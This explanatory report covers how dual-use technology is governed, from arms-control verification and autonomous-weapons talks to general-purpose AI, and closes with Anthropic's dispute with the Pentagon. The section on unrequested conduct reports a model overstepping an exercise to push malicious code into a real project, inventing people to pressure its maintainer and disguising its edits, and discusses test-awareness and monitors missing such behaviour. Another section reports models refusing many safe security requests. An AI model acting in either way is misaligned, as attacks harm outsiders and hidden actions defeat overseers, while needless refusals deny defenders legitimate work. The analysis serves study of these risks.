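A government can avoid the first test by not finding out. Britain's export criteria contain a test similar to the second. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without assessing whether its coalition had already broken the laws of war in Yemen. Ministers then made the assessment, described the possible violations as "isolated incidents" and resumed licensing in 2020.

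End-use controls restrict exports of ordinary goods based on their intended use. Under the EU regulation, an exporter may need a licence for a pump or a microchip that is not on any control list if the authorities warn that it may be meant for a chemical weapons plant, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Buyers usually evade these controls by having another company pose as the customer. Trading companies in third countries have supplied Russian missile factories with Western electronics that the manufacturers could not legally have sold to Russia.

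Officials assess a buyer once, but the weapon lasts for decades, so even an honest assessment can go out of date. The United States began delivering F-14 fighters to Iran in 1976, when the Shah was an ally. After the 1979 revolution, the aircraft belonged to an enemy government. A ban on mines doesn't depend on predicting who will govern the buyer's country.

### When can states check?

All these rules require someone to check whether states obey them. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that two features of a technology largely determine how hard this is. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. They adapt this idea from Jervis, who asked whether observers could tell offensive forces from defensive ones. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

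If the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, a state needs closer inspections to detect cheating. Those inspections also disclose other secrets when the technology is widely used. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones may learn about the country's other drones and its companies' battery designs. When both conditions hold, a treaty either requires inspections that reveal too much or cannot be checked, and governments usually reject both. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

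To test the theory, they listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in modern times. Some changed character over the years, so they counted 29 cases in all. They graded each case on both features and looked for agreements to limit the technology. The table shows how many cases in each group led to an agreement.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|
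| **Few uses** | 2 of 2 (long-range rockets after 1970, early space technology) | 3 of 6 (nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not early rockets) |
| **Many uses** | 16 of 16 (warships, aircraft, tanks and others) | 1 of 5 (biological technology since 1953, but not cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles or modern space technology) |

The agreements also differ in form, as the theory predicts. Where the military version was easy to recognise but inspections might have exposed too much, states relied on their own intelligence or restricted the inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspectors, because a ship with heavy guns and armour is hard to disguise as a merchant ship. Where the military and civilian versions looked alike but the technology had few uses, states accepted intrusive inspections, as with nuclear safeguards. In the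 "dead zone", where the versions look alike and the technology has many uses, the only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Two technologies that changed over time are more persuasive evidence than the table. In the mid-1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both before freezing missile numbers, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still launched from well-known pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

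Military and civilian uses of space technology became harder to tell apart over time. Early satellites had narrow uses that intelligence agencies could identify, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair or wreck it, and both armies and companies came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. During the first, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Reagan administration said in a 1984 report that a complete ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much. Relations between the superpowers also worsened during those years, but the first talks had stalled over such problems before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

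The table supports distinguishability strongly and integration much more weakly. States reached agreements in all 18 of the cases that were easy to distinguish and in only 4 of the other 11. Those four agreements covered 3 of the 6 cases with few uses and 1 of the other 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the four had fallen among the 11 cases at random, at least three would have been in the group with few uses about 35% of the time.

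The grading is also open to question. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and modern biological technology the same grades: hard to distinguish, few military uses, many civilian ones. Yet they put only biological technology in the dead zone, on the grounds that chemical weapons had a niche role in armed forces, although they say much the same about biological weapons. If chemical technology belongs in the dead zone, two of the six cases there produced an agreement, one of them with intrusive inspections. Agreements would then be almost as common there as in the neighbouring group, where two of five cases produced one. Motor vehicles are another doubtful case, since there is little sign that states wanted to ban them.

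An agreement also doesn't guarantee less harm. Modern firearms count as a success in this table, though tens of millions of Kalashnikovs are in circulation. The theory predicts which agreements states can verify, and these don't necessarily cover the most dangerous weapons.

### Where artificial intelligence falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors would have to examine a system's code to tell whether it is for military use, and few governments would allow that because armies and companies will use AI for so many things. This forecast comes from their theory, not from the 29 cases. Their study left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and AI often does just that. They suggest limiting how states use AI rather than what they possess, though other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

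In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies their theory to the computers that train the most advanced AI systems and is somewhat more hopeful. He places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. A data centre is large, draws a lot of power and, like a silo, is hard to hide. But the same cluster may serve university research, commercial products, spies and soldiers.

Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computation. Inspectors would not need to know what the system was for, just as the missile regime covers both satellite launchers and weapons. The EU's AI Act also uses a computing threshold to pick out some models. Like other thresholds, this one would become outdated, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation and a system can gain abilities from extra computation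 after training. Daley therefore treats large training runs only as a warning sign.

Daley also expects the detection and disclosure problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, so its rival will be less certain that it is complying and will demand more access. AI tools that help inspectors catch cheating would also help them work out secrets from innocent-looking records. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reports only compliance, but calls it "conjecture" whether this could work against a determined state. His plan also assumes that both countries want early warning, and a country that expected to win a decisive lead would have little reason to join. The dead zone may therefore be too pessimistic a forecast for rules about the size of training runs, but a reasonable one for rules about military use.

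### Research for civil use only

Some research funders restrict the purpose of work before there is anything to export or inspect. Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, required funded work to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications", and applicants filled in an ethics checklist to show that they complied. Dozens of German universities have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research. Bavaria wanted its universities to work with the armed forces, and in 2024 it banned such clauses by law.

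Mahfoud and colleagues doubt that these rules achieve much. The Horizon 2020 clause applied to the Human Brain Project, a large European effort to map and simulate the brain, but they object that a rule about researchers' intentions can hardly stop somebody else from using the results later. They give a US example, a helmet that measures blood oxygen in the brain with infrared light. Its first uses were medical. By 2006, researchers with American military funding were recommending it for detecting lies because the wearer could move about. A civil-only clause covering the medical project would have had no effect on this later military research.

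Mahfoud and colleagues would rather have regulators look for specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and military affairs. This would cover some harms that a civil-only clause doesn't, such as a government using brain stimulation to change citizens' attitudes to a minority. But funders would have to foresee uses that may be decades away, and the researchers don't explain how a funder could prevent those uses once the results are public.

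A professor of ethics at the University of Pennsylvania replied in Issues in Science and Technology that the debate confuses two senses of "dual use", civil versus military and good versus bad. The second sense became common after 2001, when Australian researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every infected animal. A civil-only clause uses the first sense, so it might exclude an army doctor's research on treating trauma but allow a study that helps a cult spread a virus.

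These clauses can still be useful because they keep the armed forces from setting a project's goals, and a sponsor's goals can determine which features engineers develop. This may delay a weapon that needs years of further engineering, but it does little when the published result is most of what a weapon-maker needs.

### Autonomous weapons

The most recent attempt to define a class of weapons concerns those that attack without a human choosing each target. Diplomats discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the blinding-laser protocol. According to United Nations records, a group of government experts met formally on the subject for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report defining such weapons. Nearly 130 countries agreed, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

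The definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems that the lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) is based on capability, not on design purpose or use. It covers a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. A system can therefore meet the definition even if its designers didn't mean it to work alone. Read literally, the definition also includes a system that soldiers normally supervise, if it has an automatic mode.

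Small changes in wording could greatly change what the definition covers. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" parts, which suggested parts that a weapon needs in order to work. A military weather station would clearly have fallen outside that wording if a missile could fire without its data. The final text refers only to parts "operating together". Sari warns that almost any sensor in a network of sensors, computers and weapons might contribute to an attack, so the definition could cover equipment that nobody designed as part of a weapon.

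The word "identify" also narrows the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records a dispute in September 2025 over whether to add it to a draft that mentioned only selecting and engaging a target. The final text contains all three verbs, so a government might argue that its weapon falls outside the definition because a human identifies the targets, even if the machine does everything else. The chair tried to limit this argument, explaining in a United Nations transcript that a system still counts if people give it only a category of targets and it determines for itself which objects in that category to attack.

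The restrictions, unlike the definition, mostly concern use. *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's December draft, would bar states from using these weapons if they cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the laws of war require. States should also restrict the types of target, the area, the length of the operation and the number of attacks. The same weapon could therefore be legal against warships in an empty sea and illegal in a city. A few provisions apply before use, such as a promise not to make weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

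This resembles the approach that Vaynman and Volpe recommend for the dead zone, and it has the weakness they describe. The draft asks each state to investigate its own violations and provides for no international inspectors. After an attack, outsiders who found a wrecked drone might still not know whether a person had approved the target, because the difference could be a software setting.

The talks have not yet produced binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, but the conference decides by consensus, and the opponents included the United States, which preferred voluntary rules, and Russia, which said existing law was enough. The experts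 will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

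## Does the purpose of a general-purpose AI system predict its use?

Most advanced AI systems lack a recognisable purpose, unlike the autonomous weapons that diplomats are trying to define. People use the same model to draft letters, write software, translate contracts and look for security flaws, and the company that trained it hoped to sell it for all of these uses and for others it hadn't thought of.

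The developer of such a model usually starts by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. It then trains the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse certain requests. The finished model's direct aim, meaning what the artefact itself has to do, is therefore something like "do what the user asks, within limits". Unlike the aim of a sea dyke, this leaves the result up to users, so a forecaster who knows the model's aim still has to find out what they want.

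The developer's ultimate aim may be to cure diseases, earn money or beat a rival, but none of these aims helps much in predicting how customers will use the model. A bank that uses the model to answer questions about accounts has a much narrower purpose. That purpose probably predicts the use of the bank's chatbot fairly well, but it predicts nothing about the other products that run on the same model.

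The stated purpose also does little to identify the dangerous models, because almost every developer says it wants to make a helpful assistant. Ihde calls inferring a technology's use from its designer's intention the "designer fallacy", but an intention this general suggests hardly any specific use to infer.

Developers have firmer intentions about what their models should not do, such as help burglars or attack strangers. Those intentions can fail when a model acquires an ability that nobody specifically aimed for, when somebody uses it for another purpose, or when it does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted.

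### Abilities that nobody singled out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well new models can break into computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December AISI had a much harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a better protected network in every completed run, without human help and by routes that the test's designers had not planted. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the results show what the models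 can do but not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that it had not explicitly trained the model for cyber attacks and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI also regards the ability as a by-product of those improvements. But developers sometimes pursue it deliberately. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model OpenAI modified for security work and offered only to vetted experts.

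Outsiders can't easily check a company's account of its training, and a company may prefer to say that a dangerous ability emerged unintentionally. "Not explicitly" could also describe training that included security problems among the coding exercises. Even if the account is accurate, the ability was foreseeable. A programmer who finds a flaw in order to repair it has already done part of an attacker's work, so anyone making a model better at programming could expect it to get better at hacking. Forge would presumably not excuse the company on the grounds that it didn't train the model to hack.

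How good the models would get was harder to foresee. AISI measures a model's cyber ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks the model can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this time was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend as well. AISI's researchers guessed too low even though they were measuring the ability itself, and someone who knew only that the developers wanted a good assistant would have had no basis for an estimate.

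### Turning a model to another purpose

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, published in 2022, describes how easily a small American company reversed the purpose of its software. Fabio Urbina and colleagues normally used the software to look for medicines that would not poison the patient. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they had it look for toxic molecules instead, and within hours it had proposed thousands that it predicted would be highly toxic. Nobody made any of them, and producing a weapon would take much more than a list of predictions. But the software could avoid toxic molecules only because it could predict toxicity, and that ability worked equally well for finding them.

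Since then, researchers have tried leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that the model learns less that could be turned to harmful use. In October 2026 AISI reported that this filtering worked well on open-weight protein models, whose weights anyone can download, but warned that the protection might not survive fine-tuning, or further training, by somebody else. Releasing the weights lets others train the model for another purpose. Keeping them private prevents this, but it protects less if a coding agent can rebuild a biological tool from the published paper, which AISI was also testing that month.

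If a company restricts a capable model, other developers may still catch up. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. On those figures, the restriction delays misuse by perhaps half a year, though AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the more recent jumps in capability as quickly.

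Redirecting an AI system to a new use often takes no technical skill. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, describe an AI-generated audio clip that appeared just before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The candidate denied that it was genuine and lost the election, but nobody has established whether the clip decided the result or whether Russia was behind it.

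In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the debate about AI and weapons has concentrated on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, while armed forces already use AI for surveillance and for choosing targets. Companies train commercial models on huge collections of text that include personal information. Most of this text was not written for military purposes, but Khlaaf and her colleagues argue that it can contribute to finding and targeting people, and that no reliable method keeps a widely available model from being useful in this way. Selling or releasing such a model therefore spreads a military capability, including to a country's adversaries. They suggest that military systems and personal data may need to be kept separate from commercial models.

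They identify a way the capability can spread, but they don't measure how much harm has resulted. An army that wants to track someone also needs phone records, cameras or drones, and the information about private citizens in a chatbot's training text may add little to those. A model probably helps more by sorting through material the army already holds, and removing personal data from the training text wouldn't prevent that. Developers also sell to armed forces, sometimes with contractual limits on what the forces may do, so some military use isn't redirection.

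### Conduct that nobody asked for

In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on hacking exercises that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual traffic. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone outside the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

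Neither Anthropic nor AISI wanted this. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe. AISI thinks the model did this to complete the exercise. AISI had not told the model to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with this kind of training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the exercise look impossible within its limits, but the model behaved the same way in some other runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

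Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs were not independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of 44.

One explanation is that Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the moment before the attack, using simulated responses instead of the real internet. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, the model would usually say, if asked, that an attack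 was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples. The prohibition was far more effective than the evidence, but 12% is still a high failure rate for an instruction not to attack someone.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was fictional. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers identified pointed towards the maintainer being simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it came from training that favours finishing tasks, but they knew too little about Anthropic's training to be sure.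 If they are right, the design purpose contributed to the attack, because Anthropic wanted a model that would persist with difficult work and that persistence led to the attack.

To see whether other models would do the same, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight of them through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reason it most often gave when it didn't go ahead. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the others are OpenAI's.

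| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
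| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The five Anthropic models presumably had much the same design purpose, yet their attack rates range from 0 to 60%. Anthropic's own tests did not reveal the difference between two of them either. It had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 attacked far less often in AISI's exercises. Opus 4.8 might have attacked more if it had not often run out of room to continue. The last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that holds back mainly for practical reasons may attack once it is capable enough to overcome them.

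It is unclear whether the newer Claude models really are safer. They were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of samples. The newer models may behave well in general, or only when they think they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the improvement. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also doubtful, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network.

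All this evidence comes from hacking exercises with the safeguards off, and AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic's own testing produced four other incidents. Anthropic says a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without access. Ordinary users rarely set a model such tasks, so their rate of incidents is probably far below 21%. But even a very low rate could matter. If agents carried out ten million long tasks a day and one in a million ended in an attack on an outsider, there would be ten attacks a day. The earlier calculation for deliberate misuse would miss all of them, because it starts with the chance that somebody wants to do harm.

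### Can a model judge its user's purpose?

A developer can't know in advance what each user wants, but it can train a model to respond to signs of a user's purpose. The model then has to apply something like the purpose rule in the chemical weapons treaty to every request, though it can't inspect users' laboratories.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 models do this. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each containing a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. For instance, a question about a weakness in a computer system might come from its owner, from someone who gives no reason, or from someone who says he wants to break in. An unsafe answer scored 0, and a safe one scored between 0 and 1 depending on how helpful it was. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the average across all models was 0.42. No model could score 1 overall,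 because a safe answer to a malicious request usually can't be very helpful. But even on the ambiguous requests alone, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.63 and the average model 0.48.

Uppaal and colleagues also measured how often a model was safe on all three versions of a task, which an average may not show. Suppose a model gives safe answers 80% of the time. It would be safe on all three versions of 80% of the tasks if its mistakes all fell on the same tasks, but only 40% if each mistake fell on a different task. Models with similar averages differed substantially on this measure. Rewording an ambiguous request slightly could also change a model's answer from safe to unsafe.

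Vague answers to risky questions were often also unsafe, because they could still reveal weak points or useful strategies. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer one and answered that in detail. These results are limited because the models were older and less capable than the Astra and Mythos models, and because the AI model that graded the answers was one of the 20.

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) judged requests by how much work would remain to turn a correct answer into a working attack, regardless of what users said they wanted. Explaining a software flaw counted as safe, while writing a complete attack program counted as unsafe. Of seven closed models, five refused every unsafe request, but they also refused 28–62% of the safe ones. Three open-weight models rarely refused anything and completed 62–68% of the safe tasks and 59–64% of the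 unsafe ones.

When most requests are safe, these models refuse many more safe requests than unsafe ones. If 10 out of 1,000 requests were unsafe, even the least restrictive of those five models would refuse about 277 safe requests to stop the 10. Some of the people refused are defending their own systems. Saebo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to defend itself with leading models, they refused some of the critical work, and the company switched to open-weight ones.

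Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because experts don't always agree on which requests are safe. Three security specialists rated the requests in the middle category, which ask for a demonstration that a flaw is real. Any two of them agreed on whether a request was safe only 82% of the time, so a model that matched one specialist perfectly would still be wrong by another's ratings in nearly one case out of five.

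A model that responds well to stated intentions may not stop people who lie about them. An attacker can claim to own the system he is targeting, just as a government that wants a bomb can say it wants electricity. A user's identity is harder to fake, which is a reason to limit a model such as GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted experts. That limit resembles an export licence more than a design feature, and a buyer can evade it, as with an export licence, by passing the product on.

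None of this would have helped in July, when the user was honest. AISI's remedies were tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and it concluded that good containment shouldn't depend on the model staying within bounds on its own. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.

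### Is AI violent by design?

Bächle and Bareis, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, think the problem is more fundamental than faulty training. They accept that AI can help medicine, research and education, but argue that it has a particular potential for violence. One reason they give is that AI has so many possible uses that nobody can predict them all. Another is that autonomous machines can divide violence into steps, such as identifying, tracking and attacking an enemy, that no longer need a person.

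The argument from unpredictable purposes doesn't establish that a technology is dangerous. A technology with countless uses will have many peaceful ones as well as many violent ones, and the number of either doesn't determine the danger. It is more useful to ask, as Klenk does about spoons and rifles, how many people the object would enable to do the harmful thing and how likely they would be to succeed. Hacking ability rates high on both measures if anyone can download it, while help with a birthday speech doesn't, even though the same model may provide both.

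Autonomy is a better reason for concern. When a task needs many people, some of them may refuse, as Rotblat did at Los Alamos, and a machine that does their work removes that possibility. In the July incident, the maintainer, who was outside the system, stopped the attack. But autonomy doesn't make a system inherently violent. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in most runs, while several other models hardly ever did in the same exercises. Unless awareness of testing explains the whole difference, training can change how an autonomous system behaves.

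Like Bächle and Bareis, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink call AI inherently dual use, but they are more hopeful about what developers can do. They wrote their report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but say the views in it are their own. They think developers could prevent or mitigate most of the risks of civilian AI to peace and security if they systematically practised "responsible innovation", which means looking for the possible harms of one's work, including harms outside one's usual field, and acting to make them less likely or less severe.

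This claim is easier to accept than it first appears, because "mitigate" covers even a small reduction, and "most of the risks" need not mean most of the expected harm. If developers dealt with nine minor risks but left one major one, most of the danger could remain. Boulanin and colleagues consulted more than 200 experts, which is a good way to learn what people in the field do but doesn't show how much harm their practices have prevented. Smaller companies told them that worries about dual use were rarely a top priority.

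Uneven practice among developers matters more for deliberate misuse than for attacks that nobody asked for. A person who wants to misuse a model can try several and settle on one that doesn't refuse, so nine careful developers may achieve little if the tenth is careless and its model is nearly as good. But each developer that prevents unrequested attacks by its own model removes some of the danger, whatever the others do. Boulanin and colleagues call managing AI's risks a collective action problem. They conclude that self-governance won't be enough and want governments to ensure that minimum standards apply to everyone.

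## Can an AI developer keep its limits when armed forces want the system?

A careful developer can only guess at the aims of most people it wants to keep away from its model. Armed forces can say openly what they want, and they have large budgets and a government that can punish a supplier for refusing. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out two uses. The dispute tests how far a maker with a clear, written purpose can hold a military buyer to it.

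### How Claude came to work for the military

Judge Rita Lin sets out most of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying largely on undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, Anthropic announced it would offer them the model through Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon's cloud service. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. One of the Pentagon's agencies vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

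Anthropic had no general objection to military work. Its terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

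In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

### The two refusals

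Anthropic had different reasons for each refusal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. A better model could remove that objection.

Amodei objected to surveillance mainly because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies have bought records of people's movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A few analysts can study only a small part of such data, but an AI system could combine records on millions of people. Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more information than its user intended. A more reliable model could fix that, but not the main problem, because it would also be better at surveillance.

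A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either use. If so, the two sides were arguing about who would decide in future, which still mattered to both because officials' plans can change while a contract is in force.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

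Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, including business unrelated to the armed forces.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. Challenges under one law must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged his use of the other law, along with the orders of 27 February, before Lin in San Francisco.

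| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under both laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic goes to both courts |
| 26 March | Lin issues a preliminary injunction, which suspends the designation before her and the wider bans |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
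| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Section 3252 of Title 10, the law before Lin, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that Congress meant the law to address covert acts and hacking. In its own 2012 instructions, the Pentagon had described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". In Lin's view, a supplier doesn't become an adversary by arguing openly about its contract.

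In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered section 4713 of Title 41, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding such a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

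The wording explains part of the difference, since a supplier is clearly a person but less clearly an adversary. But both definitions begin with sabotage, and a company that publishes its restrictions does not much resemble a saboteur. The result under section 4713 depends on how far "otherwise manipulate" extends beyond the examples before it. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that she thought the law did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not reach the free speech question.

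The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Lin discusses one case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with officials to solve the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in the military operation, but Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin saw nothing here that suggested sabotage, while Katsas saw reason to doubt that Claude would follow instructions, and his reading of the law required little more.

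Both courts also had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. The difference between the statutes doesn't explain the judges' disagreement on this question. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused a contract term. Lin replied to a similar argument from the government that the Pentagon had also accepted the restrictions for two years. The four-page memorandum behind the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

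The timing can't show which of them was right, because Amodei refused the term and explained his objections in the same public statement. A supplier that had refused privately would have been a better test, but Hegseth said no other supplier had raised such concerns. Lin was also judging a broader set of actions, which made it easier to infer punishment. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

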